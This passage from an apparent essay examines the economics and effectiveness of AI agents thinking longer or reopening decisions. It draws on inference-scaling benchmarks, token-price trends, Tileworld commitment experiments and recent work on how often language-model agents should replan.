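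On four of the six benchmarks, newer models also needed fewer tokens for tasks they could solve. Newer models solved harder tasks, and they solved them more consistently except on HealthBench. They also gained less from splitting a budget among ten separate attempts. On FrontierMath, three of the newer models did worse that way than with one long run, so they seem to have become better at continuing a line of work. These are averages, and AISI says newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

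Comparing two models of the same age removes some of the other differences between generations. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compared two open OpenAI models of the same age, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. The larger model scored higher at every budget. On SciCode, a hard test of scientific programming, it also gained about five times as much per extra token. The smaller model gained more on a benchmark of customer-service tasks, possibly because the larger one had less room to improve. GPT-5 Nano's large gain on word meanings fits this pattern.

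A given question therefore seems to go through stages as models improve. At first it is too hard and thinking doesn't help, as with the Claude models and the mazes. Later, models can solve it, but only by thinking. Eventually they can answer almost at once, and further thinking adds little.

### Where the next token stops being worth its price

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, set out a simple way to combine these curves with costs in a note from July 2026. Let *s*(*x*) be the score an agent reaches when it spends *x*, in money, tokens or time. If a full score is worth *V* in the same units, the agent should choose *x* to maximise

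*V* × *s*(*x*) − *x*

If the curve gets steadily flatter, the best *x* is where one more unit of spending raises the value of the score by exactly one unit. Before that point, the agent gains more than it spends. After it, the score may still rise, but too slowly to justify more spending, so the best stopping point usually comes before the curve is flat.

*Mine Odyssey* (2026) tests agents that have to navigate and act in a spatial environment. Claude Opus 5 completed 35.0% of the tasks at low effort and 50.6% at maximum. Each extra percentage point took about 6,400 output tokens between low and medium effort, 8,500 between medium and high, and 17,200 between high and maximum. For example, if a percentage point is worth the price of 10,000 tokens to the user, high effort is the best setting. If it is worth the price of 20,000, maximum effort is best, and an even higher setting might be better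 if one existed.

METR points out that a curve made from separate runs at different budgets may differ from one made by checking a single run as it progresses, because an agent that expects to work for a week will plan differently from one that expects to work for a day. The effort settings give curves from separate runs, which help a user choose a setting in advance. An agent deciding partway through a task whether to continue needs a curve made by checking a single run. AISI's curves are made that way, but they can't show when an agent reaches a right answer and later abandons it.

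Ruiloba Portilla's data give some idea of how the stopping point has moved. He grouped models by the half-year of their release and plotted the average score of the ten best against the number of tokens they used. Returns diminished in every period, but scores generally peaked at higher token counts in later periods. The only significant exception was a test of reasoning over long documents. In most periods, the models that used the most tokens did not have the highest scores. The curves compare different models, so a wordy but mediocre model could make scores fall at high token counts even if extra thinking helped it. The curves are better evidence that the useful range has grown than that exceeding it does harm.

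Even a more capable agent reaches a point where further thinking costs more than it is worth. An agent with a 90% chance of being right can gain at most a tenth of *V* by thinking further, because its success rate cannot exceed 100%. It should stop once that possible gain is less than the cost of the next useful piece of thinking. Greater capability moves this point earlier on questions the agent can already answer well, because less remains to be gained and the agent gets there with fewer tokens. It moves the point later on tasks that used to be out of reach. METR adds that going from 95% to 100% reliability can be worth far more than going from 40% to 45%. Where that is true, even a very reliable agent may have good reason to continue for some time.

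If thinking took no time or compute, an agent would have reason to stop only at the point where more thinking was expected to make its answer worse. Some 2025 models reached that point on questions about fruit, and with longer thinking several became more likely to give wrong answers to factual questions. The 2026 effort tests show no clear declines of this kind, though the largest study's scoring method could not have detected one. Greater capability may have removed this stopping point on many tasks, but confirming that would require testing long runs without feedback and scoring the model's final answer.

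## What a reopened question costs in money and time

Providers usually quote one price per million input tokens, which the model reads, and a higher price per million output tokens, which it writes. Thinking tokens are billed as output, even when the provider shows the user only a summary. A lower effort setting usually reduces the bill, but only a token limit caps it. If that limit cuts the model off before it answers, the user pays for the thinking but gets no answer.

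### The price of another look

If a provider charges $20 per million output tokens, an agent that reopens a decision and thinks for another 5,000 tokens spends 10 cents. If it does this at each of 1,000 steps in a long task, it spends $100. At the same price, QwQ's 862 surplus tokens on 2 + 3 would cost less than two cents.

Whether the thinking is worth 10 cents depends on the decision. Suppose reopening a decision raises the chance of choosing correctly by one percentage point. If the agent is naming a temporary file, a bad choice might waste 20 cents' worth of time, so spending 10 cents on more thinking saves only a fifth of a cent on average. If the agent is choosing a supplier and a bad choice would lose $50,000, the same 10 cents saves $500 on average.

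Suppose that 999 of the 1,000 steps are as trivial as naming the file and only one is important. An agent that knows which one is important should reopen only that step, and only if more than $10 depends on it. An agent that can't tell them apart has to reopen all of them or none. Reopening all of them costs $100 and gains about $2 on the trivial steps, so it is worthwhile only if about $9,800 or more depends on the important one. A tenfold fall in token prices would lower that threshold to about $800, whereas knowing which step is important lowers it to $10 at today's price.

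These sums exclude the cost of rereading. If the developer keeps the extra thinking in the agent's history, the agent rereads it at every later step, and the developer pays for those tokens each time. Over 100 steps, an agent that thinks for an extra 5,000 tokens per step writes 500,000 extra tokens, which cost $10, and rereads about 25 million. At an input price of $4 per million, the rereading costs about $99.

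Providers discount input they have recently processed and stored. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) put the price of these cached tokens at about a tenth of the usual price, which would reduce the $99 to about $10, as much as the thinking itself cost. They found that cached tokens made up a significant part of the cost of running SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks. A developer can avoid this expense by deleting old thinking, but that may remove the agent's record of why it confirmed a decision and make it more likely to reopen it.

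### What long chains cost the provider

Each time a model writes a token, the network compares it with all the text before it, an operation called attention. Later tokens therefore take more computation than earlier ones. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* includes a formula for estimating how much. If the prompt has *P* tokens and the model writes *G* more, the attention computation for the new tokens is proportional to

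*GP* + *G*(*G* + 1)/2

With a very short prompt, the first 5,000 tokens need about 12.5 million comparisons and the next 5,000 need about 37.5 million.

The rest of the computation is the same for every token, so the increase in attention computation hardly matters at first. The paper's formulas imply that, in a standard design, attention takes as much computation as everything else once the number of tokens reaches six times the model's hidden dimension. The hidden dimension is the number of values that represent each token inside the network. If it is 5,120, the two are equal at about 31,000 tokens, and writing a token then takes roughly twice as much computation as at the start. Some newer designs replace part of the attention with layers whose computation grows only in proportion to length.

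A long reply also takes up memory. The hardware has to store values for every earlier token until the reply is finished, which leaves less room for other customers' requests. A slow reply therefore reduces how many people the machine can serve, even if the person who asked is in no hurry. If the fifty-thousandth token is priced the same as the first, the user's bill understates what the provider would save if very long chains stopped sooner.

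Much of this computation goes into wrong answers. The same paper reports that 97% of the models it tested used more computation on their wrong answers than on their right ones. Hard problems account for some of this difference, but users still pay for wrong answers they can't use.

In *Cost-of-Pass*, Erol, El and colleagues (2025) calculate the expected cost of a correct answer, or cost-of-pass, by dividing the expected cost of one attempt by its probability of success. If an attempt costs 10 cents and succeeds a quarter of the time, a correct answer takes four attempts on average and the cost-of-pass is 40 cents. They also tested self-refinement, in which a model reviews and revises its own answer, much like an agent reopening a decision. With models from 2024 and early 2025, the improvement in accuracy rarely justified the cost of the extra tokens.

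That result is less discouraging for high-stakes decisions than it sounds, because cost-of-pass assumes that attempts are independent and that somebody can recognise a success, so a failure costs only as much as another attempt. An agent choosing a supplier may get only one. If reviewing the choice doubled the cost of thinking and raised the chance of success from 95% to 99%, the cost-of-pass would nearly double, but with $50,000 at stake the review would still be well worth its price.

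### Will thinking stay expensive?

In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argued that the latest gains in AI depend on a cost that users pay again with every question. He examines reinforcement learning (RL), in which developers let a model attempt problems and reward it for right answers. RL makes a model somewhat better at any given length of thinking, and also enables it to make good use of much longer thinking. In an early comparison that Ord discusses, most of the improvement came from chains of thought about 30 times longer. The RL added only about 1% to the cost of training, which the developer pays once, but using the model at its new level costs 30 times as much on every question.

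Ord expects this to continue because RL alone gives poor returns. OpenAI published a chart of AIME scores for o1, its first reasoning model. By Ord's reading, 100 times more thinking raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more RL raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, RL alone would need to grow 10,000-fold to raise the score from 20% to 80%. RL grew that much when developers were spending very little on it, but it now makes up a large part of training and can't grow that much again. Ord concludes in the abstract of his preprint, *How well does reinforcement learning scale?*, that most future gains from RL will require orders of magnitude more reasoning tokens.

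The following February, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, published a reply titled *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). It accepts that RL works largely by enabling longer thinking and that the first users of a new capability may pay a lot for it. But it argues that the price of a given capability then falls quickly, by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year, because hardware improves and developers train smaller models to imitate larger ones, run models more efficiently, and train them to reason more concisely.

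The reply's main example is FrontierMath. In April 2025, o4-mini at high effort needed about 43 million output tokens to get roughly 27% of the problems right. In December, GPT-5.2 at low effort needed only about 5 million. The cost fell only to about a third, because GPT-5.2 cost nearly three times as much per token. A threefold fall in eight months is about fivefold in a year, the bottom of Epoch AI's range. Ord himself reports that o3 needs about three times as many tokens as GPT-5 to match its performance, which supports this part of the reply.

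Epoch AI also doubts Ord's estimate of the returns to RL. OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of the o1 chart, so the estimate relies on slopes drawn through a few points. Better training methods can also change the slope. In one experiment, a newer RL method gained more than twice as much from extra compute as an older one, though at a much smaller scale than o1 or o3.

Ord and Epoch AI are mostly discussing different prices. Ord is concerned with the cost of reaching the highest performance available, and Epoch AI with the cost of reaching the same performance later. Gundlach and colleagues measured both. They combined archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with the number of tokens each model used on three benchmarks to estimate how the cost of a given score changed over time. They also tracked the cost of running whichever model had the best score so far.

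Two later studies define the price differently. *The plunging price of thought* (Luke Emberson and David Roodman, 2026) tracks the lowest price of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) uses list prices from across the market between January 2025 and July 2026, adjusted for capability estimated from 64 benchmarks. The table shows how much the answer depends on what the researchers hold constant.

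| What the price is for | Change per year | Source |
|---|---|---|
| A token from the same model | Falls about 7% | Zhu |
| A token from a model of given capability, averaged across the market | Falls about 40% (95% interval 10% to 59%) | Zhu |
| A given benchmark score, from the cheapest models | Falls to between a fifth and a tenth | Gundlach and colleagues |
| A given benchmark score, by the cheapest route since 2023 | Falls to about a thirteenth | Roodman |
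| A benchmark run by the best model available | Rises 3 to 18 times | Gundlach and colleagues |

A user who stays with one model saves very little from year to year, while one who switches to the cheapest model that is good enough saves a great deal. A user who always chooses the best model pays more over time for the same set of questions, because the best models have become larger and produce longer reasoning. Gundlach and colleagues explain that if computation becomes ten times cheaper but the next improvement requires a hundred times as much of it, the best result costs ten times as much as before.

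Prices have fallen a lot, but how fast is uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond, with a 90% confidence interval from 2.4 to 11.5, and 11.7-fold a year on AIME problems. Of the three benchmarks they studied, SWE-bench Verified is the most like an agent's work, but their estimate of a 4.7-fold yearly fall there comes from only 13 data points and is compatible with no fall at all.

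Prices also fall fastest for new capabilities. According to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, Emberson and Roodman found that the cost of a record score fell by about 66% a quarter at first and by 32% a quarter after two years. Over a year, the first rate would cut the cost about 75-fold and the second less than fivefold. Developers may also tune cheap models to do well on popular benchmarks, which would make the price of ordinary work appear to fall faster than it does. Epoch AI raises the same worry about small models that imitate larger ones.

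Zhu found no clear trend in the price per completed task, which would be the most useful figure for an agent. One series rose, another fell, and every interval included zero. Zhu applied a single measurement of tokens per task, from the summer of 2026, to all the earlier months, so the data couldn't show whether individual models had become more or less wordy. Zhu therefore withdrew the per-task result reported in an earlier version of the paper. The lack of a clear trend doesn't refute the thirteenfold figure, because the data covered only 14 of the 87 models that Emberson and Roodman had identified as the cheapest for some level of performance.

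The prices customers pay can move differently from list prices. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's effective price had fallen by 38% and Anthropic's by 22% in the under six weeks since the start of August. Zhu's list prices exclude discounts, so they can't show changes like these. Effective prices can also fall because customers switch to cheaper models, so these drops don't necessarily mean that the same thinking became cheaper.

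Another post from Redwood Research attributes the rising cost per task to longer tasks. It estimates that an agent costs roughly 3% as much as a human on the longest tasks that a frontier model completes half the time, and reports that this share has not risen as models have improved. Such an agent could double its bill by reconsidering decisions and still cost only about 6% as much as a human, but if the reconsidering achieved nothing, half the bill would be wasted.

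Falling prices could make more decisions worth reopening. If prices fell fivefold each year, the extra thinking about the file name would cost less than its expected gain of a fifth of a cent after about two and a half years. But this assumes that reconsidering still raises the chance of choosing the right name by one percentage point. A model that already chooses the right name 99.9% of the time can gain at most a tenth of a point, so prices would have to fall at least another tenfold. If models improve as fast as their thinking gets cheaper, trivial decisions might never become worth reopening.

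### Other uses of the same compute

The opportunity cost of a resource is the value of its best alternative use. For a user who can buy as many tokens as she wants, the opportunity cost of thinking is the money she spends on it. If an agent has a fixed budget, the opportunity cost can be much higher than the price of the tokens, because tokens it uses on one question are unavailable for another.

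AISI's runs on FrontierMath had a limit of 10 million tokens. Suppose an agent working under the same limit has a million tokens left. It could use them to recheck the first half of its proof, which would raise its chance of success by two percentage points, or to try a new approach to the second half, which would raise it by five. Rechecking then has an opportunity cost of five points and leaves the agent three points worse off than trying the new approach would. The price of tokens doesn't affect this comparison.

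To use a budget well, an agent has to divide its tokens so that one more token would gain about the same on every question it is still thinking about. If one more token would gain more on question A than on question B, the agent should move tokens from B to A. The gain from the last token is the budget's shadow price, which any further thinking has to exceed. Reopening a decision can have a positive expected value by itself and still gain less per token than the shadow price.

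A larger budget lowers the shadow price. With another 10 million tokens, the agent could try the new approach and also recheck the first half. If the budget exceeded what the agent could usefully spend on all its questions, the shadow price would be zero, and saving tokens for other questions would no longer be a reason to leave any question closed.

Whether that ever happens depends on how much work people give their agents. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of the institute's publications, reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while demand for AI chips still exceeded supply. It also estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. So far, the companies running the most capable models are finding uses for compute at least as fast as they can get it. An individual agent may still have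 far more compute than its task needs, for instance if a user gives it a large budget to rename some files.

### When delay is the larger cost

A model writes tokens one at a time, so more hardware can't eliminate the time a single chain of thought takes. At 50 tokens per second, another 5,000 tokens take 100 seconds. An agent that does this at each of 1,000 steps spends an extra $100 at the earlier price and almost 28 extra hours. Many users would mind the delay more than the expense.

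Delay costs most when an opportunity may disappear. Suppose an agent has found the last room in a hotel at $50 less than the next best option, and there is a 2% chance each minute that somebody else will book it. If the agent spends 100 seconds reconsidering, it has about a 3.3% chance of losing the room, an expected loss of about $1.65. That is more than sixteen times the price of the tokens. Even if the tokens were free, reconsidering would be worthwhile only if the agent had some real doubt about the hotel.

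Time can also limit an agent's thinking when it has no competitors. Suppose a user allows an agent $300 and 72 hours for a hard mathematics problem. At $20 per million output tokens, $300 buys 15 million. At 50 tokens per second, a single chain of reasoning produces about 13 million in 72 hours, so the two limits are close. If tokens became ten times cheaper, $300 would buy 150 million, but the single chain would still produce only about 13 million in the time allowed. The agent could spend the remaining money on parallel chains, which would help it try different approaches or check finished steps but wouldn't speed up an argument in which every step depends on the last.

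Faster hardware and more concise reasoning would reduce the delay. But the risk of losing the hotel room also depends on how quickly other customers decide. If they use agents too, and all the agents become ten times faster, the chance of losing the room in any given minute may rise about tenfold, which would cancel the benefit of the agent's own speed. An agent checking a proof has no rivals, so it keeps the whole benefit.

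An agent can sometimes avoid the delay by continuing with its plan while a second copy of the model reconsiders it. This still uses tokens, and it works only if the agent can undo whatever it does in the meantime. In the hotel example, if cancellation is free, the agent could book the room at once and then take as long as it needs to reconsider the choice.

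## Replanning in the middle of a task

An agent that changes its plan partway through a task can waste the work it has already done. Someone who drives halfway to the coast, turns back for the mountains and then changes her mind again may have a good reason for each turn but still spend the day driving. Researchers began experimenting with plans of this kind soon after Bratman's book came out.

### Bold and cautious agents

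Pollack and Ringuette built Tileworld to test rules for when an agent should think and when it should act. A simulated robot moves around a grid, avoids obstacles, and scores points by filling holes with tiles. Objects appear and disappear while the robot thinks and moves, so the hole it planned to fill may be gone by the time it arrives. Experimenters can control how the robot reasons and how fast the world changes. Pollack and Ringuette expected the best rule for reasoning to depend largely on the environment.

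*Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (Kinny and Georgeff, 1991) used a simplified Tileworld to compare two extreme rules. A bold agent carries out its whole plan before it reconsiders, and a cautious agent reconsiders at every opportunity. Pollack says in *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy* that these experiments supported commitment, and repeats the comparison in a richer version of Tileworld. In the original version, every goal was to fill a hole, and every way of filling a given hole earned the same score, so the agent had very little to deliberate about. In the new version, the agent also had to keep itself fuelled, could build stockpiles of tiles, and scored more if a tile's shape matched the hole.

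Pollack tested agents with 14 degrees of commitment to their plans in worlds that changed at 11 different rates, running each combination 51 times. The most committed agent seldom reconsidered before finishing its plan, while the least committed one stopped to weigh every change it noticed. The most committed agent scored higher on average at every rate of change, although the difference was not statistically significant in the slowest or fastest world. Its advantage was small in slow worlds, grew as the world sped up, and then shrank again.

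Pollack explains this pattern by two opposing effects. In a slow world, few new opportunities turn up and the agent has time to consider each of them, so commitment saves little. In a faster world, the agent has more opportunities to consider and less time to consider them, so it gets more done by ignoring most of them. But as the world speeds up further, the agent completes a smaller share of its tasks, and missing a good opportunity matters more. In the fastest world, both agents failed at nearly everything.

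Thinking took time in this experiment, so the committed agent's advantage could have come entirely from the time it saved. That would fit the resource argument against reopening decisions. Testing whether commitment has any other advantage requires an experiment in which planning takes no time.

### Tileworld with free planning

Schut and Wooldridge did this in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, ten years after Kinny and Georgeff's paper. Their agent scored by reaching holes on a 20-by-20 grid. Whenever it deliberated, it chose the nearest hole and planned the fastest route there. Planning took 0, 1, 2 or 4 time steps, depending on the experiment. They measured the agent's score as a share of the maximum it could in principle have achieved.

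When planning took four time steps, the cautious agent's performance suffered most, as we would expect from Bratman's argument. The agent made a new plan after every move, so if a move takes one time step, it spent about four-fifths of its time planning.

When planning took no time, the bold agent still did better than the cautious one in slow worlds. The cautious agent overtook it only when dynamism, roughly how fast the world acts compared with the agent, reached about 28. If that means the world takes 28 steps for each of the agent's, the holes lasted between about 9 and 34 of the agent's moves. Many would then have disappeared while the agent was on its way, and a bold agent keeps heading for a hole even after it has disappeared.

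The bold agent's win in slow worlds is harder to explain. Schut and Wooldridge appeal to the intuition that an agent should stick to its plan if the world is unlikely to change. That explains why free replanning wouldn't help much, but not why it would do harm. If nothing has changed, the nearest hole is still the nearest hole, and an agent that checks should carry on.

One possibility is that always choosing the nearest hole is a poor rule, and the cautious agent applied it more often. That would be a defect in the agent's reasoning. Another possibility is that reconsidering took some time even when making the plan took none, since in their theory the agent chooses at each moment between acting and deliberating. The published results don't show which explanation is right.

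Schut and Wooldridge also built an adaptive agent that decides when to reconsider. It divides the average distance to a point on the grid by the number of new holes it expects to have appeared since it last deliberated. If its current target is farther away than the result, it reconsiders. With an average distance of 8 steps and two expected new holes, for example, it reconsiders if its target is more than 4 steps away. When planning took no time, this agent outperformed both other agents at every rate of change. When planning took longer, it scored about the same as the bold agent but made far fewer moves.

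The adaptive agent became less committed to its plans as planning took longer. Schut and Wooldridge explain that the world has more time to change during a long planning period, so it is better to replan sooner. This seems to contradict the idea that time-consuming deliberation is a reason to leave plans alone. But although their general theory subtracts the time spent deliberating, the rule they used in Tileworld has no term for it. The agent may have reconsidered sooner just because more holes had appeared while it was planning, so its behavior doesn't show that reconsidering sooner was the right choice.

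These results are compatible with Pollack's, even though commitment never lowered the average score in her experiment. Her agents lost time whenever they reconsidered, so the time a committed agent saved could make up for the opportunities it missed. When planning takes no time, commitment saves less time or none, and if the world changes fast enough, the missed opportunities outweigh any time saved.

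### Language models that plan at every step

*Learning When to Plan* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison with language models. Many language-model agents reason before every action, like the cautious agent in Tileworld. Paglieri and colleagues instructed Llama-3.3-70B either never to plan or to write a plan in words every *k* steps, with *k* set to 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Between plans, the model chose its actions based on its last plan and recent observations.

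The experiments used two environments, with 100 games played for each setting. Crafter is a survival game modelled on Minecraft, in which the agent gathers resources, makes tools, fights monsters and can unlock 22 achievements. In Partially Observable Graph Search (POGS), the agent has to reach a target point in a network but can see only the part near its current position. It discovers new connections and dead ends as it goes, so it sometimes has good reason to change its plan.

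In both environments, the model did best when it planned at an intermediate frequency. The table shows the results they give for Crafter.

| When the model planned | Average reward | Average output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.343 | 560 |
| Every four steps | 0.379 | 11,511 |
| Every step | 0.349 | 38,836 |

Planning at every step took more than three times as many tokens as planning every four steps, and the model did worse. Compared with no planning at all, planning at every step improved the model's performance slightly but took 69 times as many tokens.

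The differences in reward are modest. If the reward is the share of the 22 achievements that the model unlocked, it unlocked about 8.3 per game when it planned every four steps, 7.7 when it planned at every step and 7.5 when it never planned. Paglieri and colleagues also chose the best frequency after seeing the results for every frequency, which tends to exaggerate its advantage. The finding is more convincing because it appeared in two quite different environments.

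In POGS, Paglieri and colleagues counted how often the agent returned to where it had been two steps earlier. The agent that planned at every step backtracked most, and it reached the target less often than agents that planned less frequently. The researchers plausibly interpret this as the agent repeatedly changing plans. However, the agent that never planned also backtracked a lot, and it had no plans to change. Backtracking is a sign of inefficient movement, which can come from switching plans too often or from not having one.

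The instructions may have made the switching worse. At each planning step, the model had to review its previous plan and observations and then make a plan, with no explicit option to keep the old one. It could repeat the old plan, but a request for a plan may well encourage a new one. The experiment therefore tests an agent that has to replan at every step, which is not quite the same as one that reconsiders at every step and usually keeps its plan.

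Paglieri and colleagues repeated the tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a stronger model, and say that the same general pattern held, though the individual results are less clear. Planning at every step clearly hurt Gemini in Crafter, but partly because the model confused the tag for plans with the tags it had learned to use for its own reasoning. In POGS, it did best when it never planned or planned every 16 steps, which nearly always meant planning once at the start. Paglieri and colleagues suspect that POGS was too easy for Gemini to need a plan. In TextWorld, a set of text-based games, planning helped only moderately and the results were noisy.

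A much smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, did sharply worse in Crafter and TextWorld the more it planned. Frequent planning therefore helped neither the weakest model nor the strongest in these tests, probably for different reasons. Llama's plans may have been too poor to follow, while Gemini 2.5 Flash could sometimes manage without any. Gemini dates from 2025 and ran with its reasoning turned off, so its results are a poor guide to how often a 2026 reasoning model should replan.

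### Why a new plan can do harm

To explain the peak, Paglieri and colleagues compare the benefit and cost of planning, much as Bratman compares *B* and *C*. Let *c* be the agent's context, meaning what it has observed and done so far. Let *p* be its present plan and *p′* the plan it would write if it planned now. *V*(*c*, *p*) is the future reward it can expect with plan *p*. The planning advantage is the expected gain from replacing the plan:

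*A*(plan) = E[ *V*(*c*, *p′*) − *V*(*c*, *p*) ]

The E averages over all the new plans that the model might write. Planning is worthwhile if this advantage exceeds its cost, which has three parts:

*C*(plan) = *C*(tokens) + *C*(latency) + *C*(instability)

The token cost is proportional to the length of the new plan, and the latency cost is the harm done by the delay. The instability cost is the harm from erratic or excessive replanning, such as going back and forth between two goals. Paglieri and colleagues write it as

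*C*(instability) = *k* × *f* × (1 − *Q*)

where *f* is how often the agent plans, *Q* is the average quality of its plans, and *k* is a constant (a different *k* from the number of steps between plans). They did not measure *Q* or *k*, so the formula is a hypothesis about how this harm behaves.

Suppose that plan quality, *Q*, runs from 0 to 1 and an agent with a quality of 0.6 plans at every step, so *f* is 1. Its instability cost is 0.4*k*. It can reduce this to 0.1*k* either by planning every four steps or by raising the quality of its plans to 0.9 and still planning at every step. If its plans were perfect, 1 − *Q* would be zero, and so would the instability cost, however often it planned.

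In this model, better planning removes instability. Replanning would still use tokens and add latency even with a perfect planner, because neither effect depends on the quality of the plans.

Small errors in an agent's estimates might make it switch routes often. If it has two equally good routes to its goal, these errors decide which one it prefers each time it plans. Over 100 steps, it will change route about 50 times if it plans at every step, and about 12 times if it plans every four steps. A perfect planner would keep to the route it had started, because the part already covered makes that route the shorter one.

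But the formula covers only the agent's own reward. It leaves out the harm to people who rely on the old plan, which even a perfect planner can cause by changing it.

Latency could not have affected the results, because Crafter and POGS both pause while the model generates its output. Paglieri and colleagues include latency in the formula for cases such as robotics, where the environment keeps changing while the model plans. Their tests of planning frequency also did not reduce the reward according to the number of tokens used. Even with no penalty for planning, Llama-3.3-70B did worse when it planned at every step than when it planned every four steps.

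This is evidence of a harm that cheap computing would not remove, but instability may not have been the only cause. Paglieri and colleagues also suggest that a model may overthink, or that longer prompts may distract it from the most important information. Prompt length seems a weaker explanation for the difference between planning at every step and planning every four steps, because the researchers deleted the old plan whenever the model wrote a new one and kept no more than 16 past observations.

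Their two formulas may also count some of the harm twice. Under Russell and Wefald's value of computation, an agent can keep its earlier choice if that still looks best. In the two formulas, the new plan replaces the old one even if it is worse, so the planning advantage can be negative. A bad new plan therefore lowers the advantage, and subtracting an instability cost may count the same harm again. This doesn't affect the experiments, which measured only the total effect on reward, but it would matter to anyone who tried to calculate the terms separately.

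Plans also become less useful as the agent acts and the world changes, which Paglieri and colleagues call plan drift. A general plan such as "control the centre" in chess lasts longer than a particular sequence of moves, though it gives less guidance. Plans based on an accurate picture of the world also last longer. A better planner would therefore suffer less from frequent replanning, but would usually gain less from it too, because its existing plan would still be good.

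### Training an agent to leave its plan alone

When Paglieri and colleagues told models to plan only when necessary, the models tended to plan either always or never. The researchers therefore trained Llama-3.1-8B to choose when to plan. A larger Llama model played 1,024 games of Crafter, planning at a fixed interval in each game, from every 2 steps to every 12. The small model learned to imitate these games, so it sometimes wrote a plan before acting and sometimes just acted. It then played Crafter itself, with reinforcement learning that rewarded its progress.

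The trained agent reached an average reward of 0.387, slightly above the 0.379 that the 70-billion-parameter model achieved at its best planning frequency. It wrote an average of 1,714 tokens, 85% fewer than the larger model, and needed much less computation for each token because it was about a ninth of the size.

That comparison doesn't show how much the agent gained from choosing when to plan, because the small model had trained on Crafter and the large one had not. A better comparison is with an 8-billion-parameter agent that imitated the same games with the plans removed and then went through the same kind of reinforcement learning. It scored only 0.298, which suggests planning helped. But none of the trained agents planned on a fixed schedule, so we can't tell whether choosing when to plan is better than planning every four steps.

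Two other results fit the idea that the quality of plans matters. When Paglieri and colleagues skipped the imitation stage and used only reinforcement learning, the small model scored 0.274 if it never planned and 0.210 if it was free to plan. In the second case it wrote an average of 10,819 tokens per game, so it planned heavily even though planning lowered its score. When people wrote plans for the fully trained agent, it collected a diamond and completed the game, which it had never done alone. One of these successes took about 20 attempts, so it shows that the agent could succeed with good plans but not that it usually would.

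As reinforcement learning went on, the agent planned less often and wrote shorter plans. The average gap between plans rose from 13 steps after the imitation stage to 23 after reinforcement learning, although the median rose only from 12 to 14. Paglieri and colleagues used GPT-5 mini to classify what happened to the agent's plans. By that classification, the agent completed 20% of them within 15 steps and replaced another 41% for a good reason, such as meeting a monster. The remaining 39% were not necessarily mistakes, since the agent may have completed some of those plans later. Before reinforcement learning, it completed 16% within 15 steps and replaced 35% for a good reason.

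In a further experiment, Paglieri and colleagues deducted a small amount from the agents' reward for each planning token. The agents planned less and wrote shorter plans, but their scores hardly changed. The researchers think that an agent with enough practice no longer needs to write out its reasoning, because training has built much of the strategy into how it chooses actions. If so, an agent has more to gain from stopping to replan when it is less familiar with the task.

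### A fixed cost for switching

*When Waiting is not an Option* (Harb, Bacon and colleagues, 2017) instead makes resistance to switching part of the agent's objective. The agent chooses among options, which in reinforcement learning are routines that can last for many steps, such as "go to the door", as opposed to primitive actions such as a single step to the left. The objective subtracts a fixed penalty, η, whenever the agent ends one option and chooses another, and subtracts nothing when it continues.

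A longer commitment helps because it spreads this cost over more steps. If an option continues with probability κ after each step, it lasts 1/(1 − κ) steps on average (ignoring the discount that Harb and colleagues apply to the future), and the average switching cost per step is η × (1 − κ). For an agent that chooses again at every step, κ is zero and the switching cost is η per step. If κ is 0.9, each option lasts ten steps on average and the switching cost per step is a tenth of η.

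Harb and colleagues show that this cost works as a margin in favour of the present option. The agent should switch only if the alternatives are worth at least η more than continuing, whereas without the cost any advantage would be enough. If continuing is worth 10 points and η is 0.5, the agent should ignore an alternative worth 10.3 but switch to one worth 10.8.

Agents trained with a deliberation cost, η, reportedly did better in Atari games. But the designer chooses η, so the method doesn't measure how much an agent actually loses by switching. η also shouldn't include losses that the agent can already see when it evaluates the alternative. If a driver heading for the coast turns back toward the mountains, she has to cover the same road again. She should already count that against the mountains, so adding it to η would count it twice.

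The case for options is much weaker when there is no deliberation cost. Harb and colleagues point out that an agent can achieve the best possible result by choosing each primitive action separately, so in theory it does not need longer commitments. Options help agents with limited time and computation by letting them stop deliberating until the routine ends. This is close to the challenge Cariani discusses.

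Harb and colleagues also suggest that the margin could correct for errors in the agent's estimates. If those estimates are often wrong by a point in either direction, an apparent gain of 0.3 is weak evidence that the alternative is better. An agent that acted on every such difference would switch back and forth for no good reason, as the always-planning Llama may have done. This kind of margin would be useful even if choosing again took no time or computation, and it should shrink as the agent's estimates improve. A margin that represents the time and computation used in choosing again should shrink only when choosing takes less of them.

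## Deciding cheaply when to think again

An agent that leaves most of its decisions closed needs a way to find the few worth reopening. It could estimate the value of further computation for each decision and reopen those where the value is positive. But making the estimate also takes computation. If the agent must first work out whether the estimate is worth making, it needs another estimate for that, and so on without end.

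The regress stops if the agent runs some test without first deliberating about whether to run it. The test has to be much cheaper than the deliberation it guards. Suppose deliberation costs *c*, the test costs *t*, and the test leads to deliberation in a fraction *f* of cases. An agent that always deliberates spends *c* on each decision, while one that tests first spends *t* + *fc* on average. Testing saves resources only if

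*t* < (1 − *f*) × *c*

In the earlier example, deliberating for 5,000 tokens about each of 1,000 decisions cost $100. An agent that instead spends 500 tokens testing whether to reopen each decision, and then reopens 20 of them, pays $10 for the tests and $2 for the deliberation. If each test took 4,950 tokens, the agent would pay $101 in total and would do better to skip the tests and deliberate about every decision. Even the 500-token tests, which save $88, are worthwhile only if the agent loses less than that from the decisions they wrongly leave closed.

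A quick test for when to reconsider will leave some decisions wrongly closed or reopen some needlessly. Cariani explains why by imagining a perfect test, which would pick out an alternative only when the agent would choose it after deliberating. The agent could then adopt that alternative at once and would never need to deliberate. Bratman and colleagues make nearly the same point in a footnote.

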